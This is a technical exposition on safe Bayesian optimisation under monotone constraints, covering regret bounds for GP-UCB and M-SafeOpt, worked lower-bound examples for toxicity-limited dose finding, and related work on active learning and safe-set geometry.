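For the Matérn kernel, $\gamma_T\sqrt T$ grows like $T^{(2\nu+3D)/(4\nu+2D)}$, which is sublinear only when $\nu > D/2$. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, removed this requirement by changing the regularisation, the number $\lambda$ in the formulas for the posterior mean and variance. A larger $\lambda$ makes the fitted curve respond less to noise and lowers the information gain, but it also pulls the curve further towards zero. To balance these effects, they let $\lambda$ grow with the length of the search, whereas most earlier analyses kept it constant. GP-UCB's regret then grows like $T^{(\nu+2D)/(2\nu+2D)}$, up to logarithmic factors. Losalka and Scarlett note that M-SafeOpt can use these bounds directly, because their theorems accept any valid confidence bounds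 whose multipliers never decrease.

The table compares the resulting powers of $T$. The last column gives the best rate any algorithm can guarantee without a safety constraint, up to logarithmic factors.

| Matérn smoothness $\nu$ | Variables $D$ | Constant regularisation | Growing regularisation | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/2 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 5/2 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
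| 3/2 | 4 | 1.07 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

A power above 1 gives no useful bound on regret, which can't grow faster than $T$ when $f$ is bounded. Average regret falls slowly even in the middle column, where a power of 0.72 means that halving it takes about twelve times as many rounds.

Part of the remaining gap may be unavoidable for algorithms like GP-UCB. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) describes a lower bound by Wang and Zhang for GP-UCB with Matérn kernels and exploration set by a schedule fixed in advance. Let $q_T$ be the regularisation times the square of the confidence multiplier. Under conditions on the schedule and on how often the confidence intervals hold, regret in the worst case is at least of order

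$$T^{\frac{\nu+D}{2\nu+D}}\;q_T^{\frac{\nu}{2\nu+D}} .$$

If the multiplier stays constant and the regularisation grows round by round like $t^{D/(2\nu+2D)}$, the rate that balances noise against bias, this expression simplifies to $T^{(\nu+2D)/(2\nu+2D)}$. This is Whitehouse and colleagues' upper bound, so for a GP-UCB schedule of this kind that meets the conditions, a better proof couldn't lower the exponent of $T$.

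Without a safety constraint, other algorithms reach $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ up to logarithmic factors. Ma and Scarlett list methods that use experimental design, shrink the domain or eliminate actions in batches. Hu and Simchi-Levi point out that the known optimal methods use batching or elimination to control the dependence between past noise and later choices, rather than relying on narrower intervals. They also cite a 2026 method by Takeno and colleagues that uses data thinning to separate the choice of actions from the construction of the intervals. This method also eliminates actions in phases, and long phases cause the same difficulty for a safe search as the large batches mentioned earlier.

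GP-UCB has a better regret bound when the objective is a random draw from the Gaussian process than when it is the worst function that the norm bound allows. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) proves regret of order $\sqrt T\,\log T$ for the squared exponential kernel and nearly $\sqrt T$ for Matérn kernels with $2\nu+D\le\nu^2$. The proof uses the fact that GP-UCB's readings gather around the maximum. If every reading were at the same action, the information gain would be only $\tfrac12\ln(1+T/\sigma^2)$, far below the worst case $\gamma_T$. *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) relaxes the Matérn condition to $\nu>2$. For $\nu=5/2$ and two variables, the older condition fails because $2\nu+D=7$ is more than $\nu^2=6.25$, but the newer one holds.

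These results don't automatically apply to M-SafeOpt, which favours uncertain actions over those that look best and has to take readings at the safe boundary even when the maximum is elsewhere. A similar proof would need to show that both kinds of readings eventually gather in small regions.

### The comparison experiments

Losalka and Scarlett compared M-SafeOpt with SafeOpt-MC and the purely exploratory PredVar on four problems, running each experiment five times. They let SafeOpt-MC use monotonicity by treating the actions on the certified boundary as its expanders, and ran it without a Lipschitz constant. All three algorithms used a Matérn kernel with $\nu=5/2$, length scales learned from the data, and a fixed confidence multiplier of 3, well below what the theory usually requires. For M-SafeOpt, they computed $L_f$ and $L'_g$ from the true functions.

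| Problem | Grid of actions | Noise variance | M-SafeOpt's regret compared with SafeOpt-MC's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-drug trial | 200 × 200 | 0 | Lower |
| Branin-type function | 200 × 200 | 0 | Lower |
| Hartmann-3 function | 75 × 75 × 75 | 0 | Lower |
| Pendulum swing-up | 100 × 100 | 0.05 | Similar |

In the simulated trial, $s$ is the dose of one drug, from 0 to 1, and $x$ is the dose of another, from 0 to 2. Toxicity and benefit are

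$$g(s,x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2s-x}}, \qquad f(s,x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,1-2s-x+4s^2+x^2}} .$$

M-SafeOpt soon stopped exploring doses of the second drug between 1 and 2, where it could rule out a better result. At low doses of the second drug, it stopped raising the dose of the first, so the boundary it certified stayed well below the true one. This is intended, because mapping the whole safe region would have reduced the benefit without improving the final choice. PredVar, by contrast, sampled throughout the safe region.

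The problem suits an algorithm that avoids unnecessary expansion. Benefit peaks at $s=0.25$ and $x=0.5$, where toxicity is about 0.73. The assumption that $s=0$ is safe for every $x$ requires a toxicity limit of at least 0.88, the value at $s=0$ and $x=2$. The best dose is therefore well inside the safe region and the Lagrange multiplier is zero, although $L_f/L'_g$ is about 12. The functions are also unrealistic as a model of a drug, since toxicity is 0.5 when both doses are zero.

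The Branin-type problem tests the safety boundary more directly. The objective is a scaled version of the standard Branin test function, with three local optima on the unit square. The safety function rises linearly with $s$, at a rate that varies strongly with $x$. One of the three optima is unsafe, and some nearly optimal actions lie just beyond the safe boundary, which makes it hard to decide when to stop expanding. M-SafeOpt still had lower regret than both alternatives, so its advantage wasn't limited to problems whose optimum is far from the boundary. It tried no unsafe actions in this experiment or the simulated trial.

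For the Hartmann-3 function, another standard test with three variables, the constraint is $s+x_1^2+x_2^3\le 2$. M-SafeOpt reached the best safe action with sublinear regret, while the other two methods' regret was not sublinear. But with the usual sign, the function's peak is near $(0.11, 0.56, 0.85)$, where the constraint function is about 1.0, so there was again little need to search near the limit of 2. The constraint's slope in $s$ is also exactly 1 everywhere, so the test did not cover a small $L'_g$.

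The pendulum problem is the only one of the four with noisy readings. The algorithm chooses a starting angle and a single push, and the simulator runs for 100 time steps. The objective rewards swings that approach the upright position slowly, and the pendulum's angular speed must never exceed 9. M-SafeOpt and SafeOpt-MC performed similarly when the goal was to find the best safe action overall, while PredVar had higher regret.

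The three clear wins therefore come from noise-free problems, where one reading can shrink an interval almost to nothing. In a real trial, much of the work of expansion is repeating noisy readings near the limit, and the experiments give little evidence about how much of that work M-SafeOpt saves. They also leave out GoOSE, which expands only towards actions that its optimiser proposes and would have been a closer comparison than SafeOpt-MC.

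## What goes wrong if either growth bound fails?

M-SafeOpt's regret bound contains the ratio $L_f/L'_g$, so it gives no guarantee without a minimum growth rate for toxicity and a maximum growth rate for benefit. In an appendix, Losalka and Scarlett argue that any safe algorithm needs these two assumptions, or similar ones, for a meaningful regret bound, so the requirement isn't merely a weakness of the proof.

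Their argument uses the simplest case, with a single $x$. Suppose toxicity stays at $h-\varepsilon$, just below the limit $h$, over a long range of doses and crosses the limit somewhere beyond that range. Telling a toxicity of $h-\varepsilon$ from one of $h+\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ noisy readings, so locating the crossing point, even to within 0.01, becomes arbitrarily hard as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The algorithm needs that point to find the best safe dose, unless benefit is flat too.

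If $L_f$ does not limit how fast the benefit rises, the benefit can jump just below the true boundary. Noise almost always leaves a small error in the estimated boundary, and with such a jump even a tiny error adds a fixed amount of regret in every round.

Losalka and Scarlett make both points informally and don't prove a lower bound on regret. A few short worked examples, which are not from their paper, show that the argument is sound and how much regret can result if either bound fails.

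### Worked derivation: two plateaus

Let $h=1$ and let benefit be $f(s)=s$. Let $\psi$ be a smooth curve that rises from 0 at dose 0 to 1 at dose 0.2 and stays at 1 from there on. Let $\chi$ be another smooth curve that is 0 up to dose 0.9 and then rises. Toxicity is one of two functions:

$$g_{\text{low}} = 0.5 + (0.5-\varepsilon)\,\psi + \chi, \qquad g_{\text{high}} = 0.5 + (0.5+\varepsilon)\,\psi + \chi .$$

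Both functions start at 0.5, never decrease, and level off at dose 0.2. The low plateau is at $1-\varepsilon$, so every dose up to 0.9 is safe, while the high plateau is at $1+\varepsilon$, so every dose from 0.2 upwards is unsafe.

Suppose the algorithm is allowed to take readings on the plateau, where the noise has standard deviation $\sigma = 1$, and let $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The natural test is to check whether the average of $n$ readings is above or below 1. That average has standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$, so the test is wrong 5% of the time when $0.01\sqrt n = 1.645$, which gives $n \approx 27{,}000$.

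A safe algorithm does worse, because it can't try the plateau until it has determined which curve is the true one. Below dose 0.2 the curves differ by only $2\varepsilon\psi$, less than on the plateau, so it needs more than 27,000 readings to tell them apart. If the true curve has the low plateau, the algorithm loses at least 0.7 per round while taking these readings, or about 19,000 in total.

The same comparison gives a lower bound on regret. Let $E$ be the event that the algorithm tries a dose of 0.2 or more at some point in $T$ rounds. With the high plateau any such dose is unsafe, so a safe algorithm must keep the probability of $E$ at or below $\delta$. Readings of benefit don't help, because benefit is the same in both cases. Readings of toxicity differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on average. With normal noise, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two possible records of the trial,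 a measure of how easy they are to tell apart, is then at most $2T\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2$. Pinsker's inequality converts this into a limit on how much the probability of any event can differ between the two cases:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{low}}(E) \;\le\; \Pr\nolimits_{\text{high}}(E) + \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt T}{\sigma} \;\le\; \delta + \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt T}{\sigma}.$$

Setting $\varepsilon = \sigma/(2\sqrt T)$ makes the last term one half. With $\delta = 0.05$, the algorithm then has at least a 45% chance of staying below dose 0.2 for the whole trial even though the plateau is safe. If it does, its regret is at least $0.7\,T$. A sublinear regret bound that holds with 95% probability for both curves is therefore impossible.

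The curves in this argument depend on $T$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, an algorithm may eventually gather enough evidence to move onto the low plateau, but no single sublinear bound on its regret holds for every $\varepsilon$.

If the plateau is exactly at $h$, a single curve is enough to force linear regret. The plateau is safe, but for any fixed number of rounds, its readings are almost the same as those from an unsafe plateau at $h+\varepsilon$ if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. With probability at least $1-\delta$, an algorithm that is safe on all of those unsafe-plateau curves must therefore stay below dose 0.2 forever, so its regret grows by at least 0.7 in every round.

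### Why a norm bound does not help

The algorithm is also given a bound $B$ on the RKHS norm of toxicity, but if $B$ is even slightly larger than the norm of one curve, it allows both curves once the trial is long enough. This is because the curves differ by $2\varepsilon\psi$, whose norm is $2\varepsilon\|\psi\| = \sigma\|\psi\|/\sqrt T$ when $\varepsilon = \sigma/(2\sqrt T)$, and this shrinks to zero as the trial gets longer. The argument works for the Matérn kernels, whose function spaces on $[0,1]$ contain every infinitely smooth curve, including ones with flat stretches.

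The squared exponential kernel needs a different pair, because a function in its space can't be flat over an interval unless it is constant everywhere. Take $h=0$, a length scale of 1, and

$$g(s) = \varepsilon\,(s-c)\,e^{-(s-c)^2/2},$$

with $c$ equal to either 0.2 or 0.9. Both curves increase strictly over the whole range of doses, and both have norm at most $\varepsilon$. One reaches the limit at dose 0.2 and the other at dose 0.9, yet they never differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. The calculation for the plateaus applies without change.

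### When safe readings reveal nothing at all

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, prove a result of this kind in a more general setting. Their learner has to keep an unknown constraint function at or below zero in every round, and the function can belong to any known class. They consider a set of safe actions with two properties. First, even a learner that knew the constraint's exact values on this set could not certify any action outside it, because for every such action some function in the class fits those values and makes the action unsafe. Second, every action in the set is worse than the best safe action by at least $c^*$. A learner that starts with this set can never safely leave it, so its regret is at least $c^*T$.

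The plateau exactly at $h$ is an example, with the doses up to 0.2 as the set and $c^* = 0.7$. If the plateau is at $h-\varepsilon$ instead, knowing the toxicity exactly up to dose 0.2 would be enough to show that slightly higher doses are safe, so that case is not an example. The obstacle there is the time needed to average out the noise.

Sridharan and Yoo also give a simpler example, in which the constraint is linear and the only action known to be safe is the zero vector. A linear function is zero there whatever its slope, so the learner finds out nothing about the slope however many times it tries that action. This happens even though the ordinary conditions for learning all hold, since the class of functions is simple and good methods exist for both estimating the constraint and minimising the loss.

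Sridharan and Yoo's upper bound contains a counterpart of $L_f/L'_g$. Their algorithm picks a promising action that might be safe, then switches to one that is certainly safe. The bound depends on the largest possible ratio of the loss added by this switch to the remaining uncertainty about the constraint at the action taken. When the constraint applies a fixed increasing curve to an unknown linear function, they bound this ratio by an expression that grows with the Lipschitz constant of the loss and with the curve's largest slope divided by its smallest. If the curve is flat anywhere in the relevant range, this bound on the ratio is infinite. Their analysis needs a positive minimum slope even though it assumes that the learner sees the losses of all actions after each round.

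Another solution is to relax the safety requirement. Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, study a learner that compares several options, each with its own monotone response, to find the one with the highest safe value. To rule out an option, the learner needs an upper limit on the best value that option can safely reach. They point out that monotonicity and smoothness can't guarantee such a limit if the learner tries only safe points. They therefore let the learner slightly exceed the threshold, up to $h+\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$. In the plateau example with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a tolerance of 0.02 would make both plateaus permissible, so the learner could try them without first finding out which one it was on. However, some patients might then receive doses above the original limit.

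### Jumps in benefit

To see what $L_f$ contributes, suppose toxicity rises in a straight line with slope $L'_g$ and reaches the limit at dose $a$. Moving the line up by $D = \sigma/\sqrt T$ lowers that dose to $a - D/L'_g$. Over $T$ rounds, the probability of any event differs between the two lines by at most $\sqrt T D/(2\sigma) = 1/2$. An algorithm that is safe on the upper line with 95% probability therefore has at least a 45% chance of never going above $a - D/L'_g$ on the lower line.

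With $\sigma = 0.1$, $T = 10{,}000$ and $L'_g = 1$, the distance between the boundaries is only 0.001. If benefit rises at 2 per unit of dose, stopping that far short of the true boundary adds 0.002 to regret per round, or 20 over the whole trial. If benefit instead jumps by 0.5 within that distance, it adds 0.5 per round, or 5,000 in total. A longer trial would narrow the gap, but a jump exactly at the true boundary would remain out of reach, and regret would keep growing linearly.

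A jump in benefit causes this harm only if it lies between the certified boundary and the true one. Once the search has certified the doses around a jump, the algorithm can use the higher benefit beyond it. Jumps above the safe range are irrelevant.

The same pair of lines shows that the ratio in M-SafeOpt's regret bound is unavoidable. If benefit rises steadily at rate $L_f$ and the gap $D/L'_g$ fits within the range of doses, the regret on the lower line is, with at least 45% probability, no less than

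$$L_f\cdot\frac{D}{L'_g}\cdot T \;=\; \frac{L_f}{L'_g}\,\sigma\sqrt T .$$

This holds even if the algorithm knows the benefit curve, both growth bounds and the slope of the toxicity line. M-SafeOpt's upper bound is larger because it also contains the confidence multiplier and the information gain, but no safe algorithm could remove the ratio in general.

In practice, a finite $L_f$ is the easier assumption to satisfy. Losalka and Scarlett note that for many common kernels, including Matérn kernels with $\nu > 1$, every function in the RKHS is Lipschitz. In the earlier example with $B=2$ and a squared exponential kernel of length scale 0.2, the slope cannot exceed 10, so benefit can rise by at most 0.01 over a gap of 0.001.

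The rough kernel $e^{-r/\ell}$ gives no such limit on the slope, but the norm bound still restricts changes over a distance $r$ to $B\sqrt{2r/\ell}$. With the same $B$ and $\ell$, benefit could rise by up to 0.2 over that gap. If the error in the boundary shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, the loss per round shrinks like $t^{-1/4}$ and adds up to regret of order $T^{3/4}$. So an infinite $L_f$ doesn't always mean linear regret, which fits Losalka and Scarlett's remark that similar assumptions with different details might work instead.

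### Why strict monotonicity is not enough

A constraint can be strictly increasing and still have no positive $L'_g$ if its slope is zero at a single point, as with the curve $s^2$ earlier. Losalka and Scarlett note that the slope can also be zero at an inflection point.

A zero slope makes the largest safe dose hard to locate if it occurs at that dose. If $g(s)=s^2$ and $h=0.25$, the largest safe dose is 0.5, where the slope is 1. The zero slope at dose 0 doesn't affect how accurately the algorithm can locate this boundary. The function $g(s) = h + 4(s-0.5)^3$ is also strictly increasing and has the same largest safe dose, but its slope there is zero. At dose 0.4, its toxicity is only 0.004 below the limit, whereas a line with slope 1 would be 0.1 below. Detecting a margin 25 times smaller takes about 625 times as many readings.

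M-SafeOpt's theorem excludes both curves because neither has a positive $L'_g$ over the whole range. A condition that only restricts behaviour near the boundary can hold for one curve and fail for the other.

### A weaker growth condition

Let $s_b$ be the largest safe dose for a given $x$, and suppose that for every $s$ below it

$$h - g(s) \;\ge\; c\,(s_b-s)^p, \qquad c>0,\; p\ge 1 .$$

This condition requires toxicity to be clearly below the limit at doses well below the boundary, but it allows $g$ to flatten near the boundary. If $L'_g$ is positive, the condition holds with $p=1$ and $c=L'_g$. The curve $s^2$ with $h=0.25$ satisfies it with $p=1$ and $c=0.5$, since $0.25-s^2 = (0.5-s)(0.5+s)$. The cubic satisfies it with $p=3$ and $c=4$.

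Suppose that the confidence interval at the certified boundary $b$ has width $w$, so that toxicity there is at least $h-w$. Then $c\,(s_b-b)^p \le w$, and

$$s_b - b \;\le\; \Big(\frac{w}{c}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad \text{benefit lost} \;\le\; L_f\Big(\frac{w}{c}\Big)^{1/p} .$$

With one variable, if repeated readings near the boundary narrow the interval in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$, the loss in round $t$ is of order $t^{-1/(2p)}$. Summing these losses over $T$ rounds suggests regret of order $T^{1-1/(2p)}$, up to logarithmic factors. The table uses $c=1$.

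| $p$ | Largest error in dose when $w=0.01$ | Extra readings needed to halve the error | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4 times as many | $T^{1/2}$ |
| 2 | 0.10 | 16 times as many | $T^{3/4}$ |
| 3 | 0.22 | 64 times as many | $T^{5/6}$ |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1,024 times as many | $T^{9/10}$ |

Using this condition in M-SafeOpt changes only the formula for the highest dose that might still be safe, which becomes $b + \big((h-\text{LCB}^g(b))/c\big)^{1/p}$, or 1 if that is smaller. The earlier proof then bounds the regret in round $t$ by $4u_t + 2L_f(2u_t/c)^{1/p}$, where $u_t$ is again the uncertainty at the chosen action. For $p=1$ this is the original bound.

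The exponent can't be improved in general. Let toxicity be $h - c\,(a-s)^p$ below its boundary $a$, and compare it with the same curve moved up by $D=\sigma/\sqrt T$. The second curve reaches the limit at $a-(D/c)^{1/p}$ and satisfies the growth condition with the same $c$ and $p$. As with the two lines, a safe algorithm has at least a 45% chance of staying below the earlier boundary throughout when the later one is correct. If benefit rises at rate $L_f$, its regret is then at least

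$$L_f\Big(\frac{D}{c}\Big)^{1/p}\,T \;=\; L_f\Big(\frac{\sigma}{c}\Big)^{1/p}\,T^{\,1-1/(2p)} .$$

As $p$ grows, the exponent approaches 1, the linear regret of the plateau.

### Comparison with active learning

Castro and Nowak (2008), in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, study a similar problem without a safety constraint. A learner has to find an unknown threshold between 0 and 1. For each point it chooses, it receives a random yes-or-no label, with "no" more likely below the threshold and "yes" more likely above it. Near the threshold the labels become close to coin flips, but the probability of "yes" differs from one half by at least $c$ times a power of the distance to the threshold. The exponent plays the role of $p$.

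Their method is a noisy version of bisection. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible thresholds, asks for a label near its median, updates the distribution and repeats. On a grid with spacing $r$, the labels at the grid points differ from coin flips by an amount of order $r^p$, provided the threshold isn't too close to one of those points. The method then needs roughly $\log n / r^{2p}$ labels. With $n$ labels available, the error in the threshold is therefore of order

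$$\Big(\frac{\log n}{n}\Big)^{1/(2p)} .$$

Because the threshold might lie almost on a grid point, Castro and Nowak run the search on three grids, each slightly offset from the others. At most one grid can be badly aligned, so they accept the location on which two agree.

Apart from the logarithm, this is the same rate as for the safe boundary. Castro and Nowak also prove a lower bound on classification error that matches their method's error up to a logarithmic factor. In an earlier paper, *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, they obtained the lower bound by comparing two distributions, much like the comparison of the two toxicity curves. As $p$ grows, choosing the points adaptively loses its advantage over spreading them evenly, because a flat curve gives the learner no information about where to sample.

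They consider $p=1$ the most likely case in practice, because errors in measuring the position of a point smooth out the curve around the threshold. This gives some hope that very flat boundaries are uncommon, but their argument is about classification, and they don't test it on toxicity data.

Active learning and safe search differ most when the curve jumps at the threshold. This is the easiest case for an active learner, whose error falls exponentially with the number of labels because each label can rule out a large part of the range. A safe search can't bisect the range because it would have to try unsafe doses. If toxicity stays well below the limit and then jumps past it, readings at safe doses give no warning. Safe algorithms avoid this by assuming a norm bound with a continuous kernel, which rules out jumps in toxicity.

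Castro and Nowak also let the threshold depend on other variables, as a safe dose may depend on age. The learner finds the threshold separately at several settings of these variables and interpolates between them. With one extra variable, $p=1$ and a boundary that is only Lipschitz, the best possible classification error falls like $n^{-2/3}$, compared with $n^{-1}$ for a single threshold. Smoother boundaries bring the rate closer to $n^{-1}$, because the learner can then infer more from each setting about nearby ones.

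### The sharpness of a safe set

When the constraint is flat, a small uncertainty about toxicity excludes a long range of safe doses. In several dimensions, the shape of the safe set can have the same effect. In *The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set*, Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023) study a system that responds to an action $a$ with a vector $y = \Theta a$, where $\Theta$ is an unknown matrix. The response must stay in a known safe set, and the reward is a known $M$-Lipschitz function of the response.

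If the learner can predict the response only to within a distance $\Delta$, it has to aim for points at least that far from the edge. Hutchinson and colleagues call these points the shrunk version of the set, $\mathcal D_\Delta$. The sharpness of the set is the greatest distance from any of its points to the nearest point in the shrunk version:

$$\text{Sharp}_{\mathcal D}(\Delta) = \sup_{y\in\mathcal D}\ \inf_{z\in\mathcal D_\Delta} \|y-z\|_2 .$$

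$\Delta$ corresponds to the width $w$ in the dose problem, and sharpness corresponds to the distance $s_b-b$. By keeping away from the edge, the learner gives up at most $M$ times the sharpness in reward. At a corner with an angle $\theta$ of at most 90 degrees, the learner has to retreat by $\Delta/\sin(\theta/2)$, which is $1.4\,\Delta$ for a right angle and $11.5\,\Delta$ for an angle of 10 degrees.

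Their algorithm has the same two phases as SGP-UCB, starting with $T'$ rounds of random safe actions. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the regret bound is

$$R_T \;\lesssim\; T' \;+\; T\cdot\text{Sharp}_{\mathcal Y}\!\big(1/\sqrt{T'}\big) \;+\; \sqrt T .$$

The set $\mathcal Y$ consists of the safe responses that the available actions can produce. Its sharpness matters more than the original safe set's, because restricting the actions may cut off part of the original set and create a new narrow corner. If sharpness is at most proportional to $\Delta$, the best $T'$ is of order $T^{2/3}$, and so is the regret.

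Hutchinson and colleagues show that this proportional bound holds for every polytope (a bounded set with flat faces) that has an interior. The constant gets larger as the faces that meet at a corner get closer to parallel. The bound extends to sets they call polytope-sharp, in which every point belongs to some polytope that has an interior and lies within the set. Every closed and bounded convex set with an interior is polytope-sharp, because joining a small cube inside the set to any point of the set forms a polytope that, by convexity, also lies within the set. Some non-convex sets are polytope-sharp too.

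The table applies the definition and the regret bound to a few shapes in the plane.

| Safe set | Sharpness for small $\Delta$ | Polytope-sharp? | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | $\Delta$ | Yes | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Square or L-shape | $1.4\,\Delta$ | Yes | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Cusp $\lvert y_2\rvert \le y_1^2$, with $0\le y_1\le 1$ | About $\sqrt\Delta$ | No | $T^{4/5}$ |
| Disc with a line segment sticking out | At least the segment's length | No | Linear |

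The cusp corresponds to a constraint that flattens near the limit. For a cusp $|y_2|\le y_1^p$, the learner must stay about $\Delta^{1/p}$ from the tip, the same power as in the growth condition. The line segment corresponds to a plateau exactly at $h$. Every point on it is safe, but even the smallest uncertainty about the response rules out the whole segment.

The $T^{2/3}$ regret rate for well-shaped sets comes from the separate exploration phase, not the geometry. For linear losses and a linear constraint, Sridharan and Yoo achieve $\sqrt T$ regret, up to a logarithmic factor, by learning the constraint while optimising.

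Hutchinson and colleagues tested the effect of sharpness in simulations with three octahedra, one regular and two stretched along one axis by factors of two and three. They placed the best response at the sharpest corner and ran six trials for each shape. Regret after the exploration phase was consistent with sublinear growth and varied with sharpness. But stretching also moved the best corner two or three times farther from the origin. In a linear model, larger actions make the response harder to predict, so sharpness may not explain all of the difference in regret.

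## Must the algorithm know the growth bounds, or is it enough that they exist?

Assuming that toxicity always rises by some positive amount per unit of dose is much weaker than assuming that it rises by at least 0.5. Losalka and Scarlett make the stronger kind of assumption, that the growth bounds hold and the user gives the algorithm valid numbers for them. The examples with linear regret show only that the bounds must hold. Whether the algorithm also needs the numbers depends on the goal of the search.

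M-SafeOpt uses the growth bounds only to decide whether to keep raising the dose for a given $x$ and whether to drop that $x$, not to certify actions as safe.

In the earlier two-drug example, companion B guarantees a benefit of 0.6. Companion A's certified boundary is at dose 0.3, where the benefit is at most 0.4, but a dose of 0.5 might be safe and give as much as 0.8. Suppose it is safe and does give 0.8. If the user sets $L_f$ to 0.5 instead of 2, the algorithm calculates that a higher dose with A could give at most $0.4 + 0.5\times0.2 = 0.5$. This is less than B's 0.6, so the algorithm drops A and loses up to 0.2 of benefit in every later round. Setting $L'_g$ to 2 instead of 0.5 has the same effect, because the algorithm then calculates that the highest dose that might be safe is 0.35.

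A mistake in the norm bound $B$ is more serious, because $B$ sets the width of the confidence bounds used to certify actions as safe. *PACSBO* (2024), which introduces an algorithm that estimates the norm from data, points out that too high a value can make the search overly conservative and too low a value can make it unsafe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* cites numerical experiments in which an invalid norm bound led to significant safety violations. The algorithm in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) relies on a known Lipschitz constant and bounded noise for safety instead of a norm bound.

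| Constant | What the algorithm uses it for | Possible result of an invalid value |
|---|---|---|
| $L$ in SafeOpt | Certifying new actions | Unsafe actions |
| $B$ for toxicity | Setting the width of the safety bounds | Unsafe actions |
| $L_f$ and $L'_g$ in M-SafeOpt | Choosing among certified actions | Lost benefit |

Values of $L_f$ and $L'_g$ that are valid but too cautious also reduce the benefit somewhat, because they make the algorithm explore more than it needs to. The regret proof quantifies this loss. Let $\kappa$ be the ratio $L_f/L'_g$ for the tightest valid constants, and $\hat\kappa$ the ratio for the user's values. As before, $F_t$ is the benefit already guaranteed in round $t$, and $u_t$ is the uncertainty at the chosen action.

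The first half of the proof shows that the best safe action is at most $2(1+\kappa)u_t$ better than $F_t$. It needs the supplied values to be valid, because otherwise the algorithm might have dropped the best $x$, but the ratio in the result is the true one. The second half shows that the action tried is at most $2(1+\hat\kappa)u_t$ worse than $F_t$, and this ratio comes from the tests the algorithm actually ran. So

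$$r_t \;\le\; (4 + 2\kappa + 2\hat\kappa)\,u_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the regret in round $t$. If the true ratio is 4, exact knowledge gives a factor of 20. A supplied ratio of 12 raises it to 36, so overstating the ratio threefold less than doubles the bound. No amount of knowledge removes the term with $\kappa$.

### When the search can do without the values

One case is a search for the best dose for every $x$, such as every patient age, when benefit and toxicity both rise with dose. The best dose at each age is then the largest safe one, so the algorithm doesn't have to decide whether raising the dose is worthwhile. It can run M-SafeUCB on the toxicity readings alone. Toxicity at the dose tried is at most $2\beta^g\sigma^g$ below the limit, and the ratio of the growth bounds converts this into lost benefit:

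$$f(s_*^{(x_t)},x_t) - f(s_t,x_t) \;\le\; \frac{L_f}{L'_g}\;2\beta_t^g\,\sigma_{t-1}^g(s_t,x_t),$$

where $s_*^{(x_t)}$ is the best safe dose for the $x$ tried in round $t$. The ratio appears in the bound but nowhere in the algorithm. In the earlier M-SafeUCB example, toxicity at the chosen dose was at most 0.096 below the limit. With a ratio of 4, the dose gives up at most 0.38 of benefit. An investigator who doesn't know the ratio can run the same trial and get the same doses, but can't work out that figure.

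This doesn't carry over to a search for the single best action, because M-SafeUCB's rule would keep returning to any age or companion drug whose boundary was uncertain, even if its benefit was clearly poor. The version of M-SafeOpt for two increasing functions therefore still uses both constants to drop values of $x$.

The values are also unnecessary if only the final recommendation counts. Suppose the algorithm never drops an $x$, always treats boundary actions as expanders, and tries the most uncertain candidate in each round. The first half of the proof then needs no supplied constants, because the boundary action for the best $x$ is always on the list. In the round with the smallest $u_t$, the certified action with the highest lower confidence bound for benefit is within $2(1+\kappa)u_t$ of the best safe action. The smallest $u_t$ is no larger than the average, so the simple regret is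 of order

$$(1+\kappa)\,\frac{U_f+U_g}{T},$$

where $U_f$ and $U_g$ are the total uncertainties from M-SafeOpt's regret bound. This result isn't in Losalka and Scarlett's paper, but it fits their experiments, in which SafeOpt-MC and PredVar used neither constant and still did well when scored on their best guesses. The numerical values of $L_f$ and $L'_g$ matter because exploration during the search has a cost.

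If the kernel is smooth enough, the algorithm can calculate a valid $L_f$ from the norm bound it already has. For a squared exponential kernel, the earlier derivation gave $L_f = B/\ell$. If the kernel has a separate length scale for each variable, only the one for $s$ matters, because $L_f$ concerns changes in $s$ with $x$ held fixed. The calculated $L_f$ may be well above the smallest valid value, but the bound on $r_t$ implies that this does only moderate harm. The algorithm can't calculate $L'_g$ from a norm bound, because such a bound also allows curves that hardly rise at all.

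### Ordinary bandits with an unknown Lipschitz constant

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an option and sees only the reward of the option it chose. A poor choice lowers the total reward, but no choice is forbidden. With finitely many options, the standard UCB algorithm doesn't need to know the Lipschitz constant $L$, and its regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$. *Lipschitz Bandits* (Magureanu, Combes and Proutiere, 2014) shows that a learner that knows $L$ can reduce regret by a constant factor, because the rewards it sees from one option then also tell it about neighbouring options.

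When the options fill the cube $[0,1]^d$, the learner has to limit how many it compares. A simple method divides each side into $m$ equal parts and treats each of the $m^d$ resulting bins as a single option. Over $T$ rounds, ignoring differences within a bin costs at most $TL/m$, while finding the best bin costs on the order of $\sqrt{Tm^d}$. Balancing the two gives $m \approx L^{2/(d+2)}T^{1/(d+2)}$ and regret of order

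$$L^{d/(d+2)}\,T^{(d+1)/(d+2)} .$$

No algorithm can improve on this order for all functions with Lipschitz constant $L$. A learner that doesn't know $L$ can set $m \approx T^{1/(d+2)}$. Its regret still grows at the best possible rate in $T$, but is proportional to $L$. In one dimension with $L = 64$, the factor in front of $T^{2/3}$ is 64 instead of 4.

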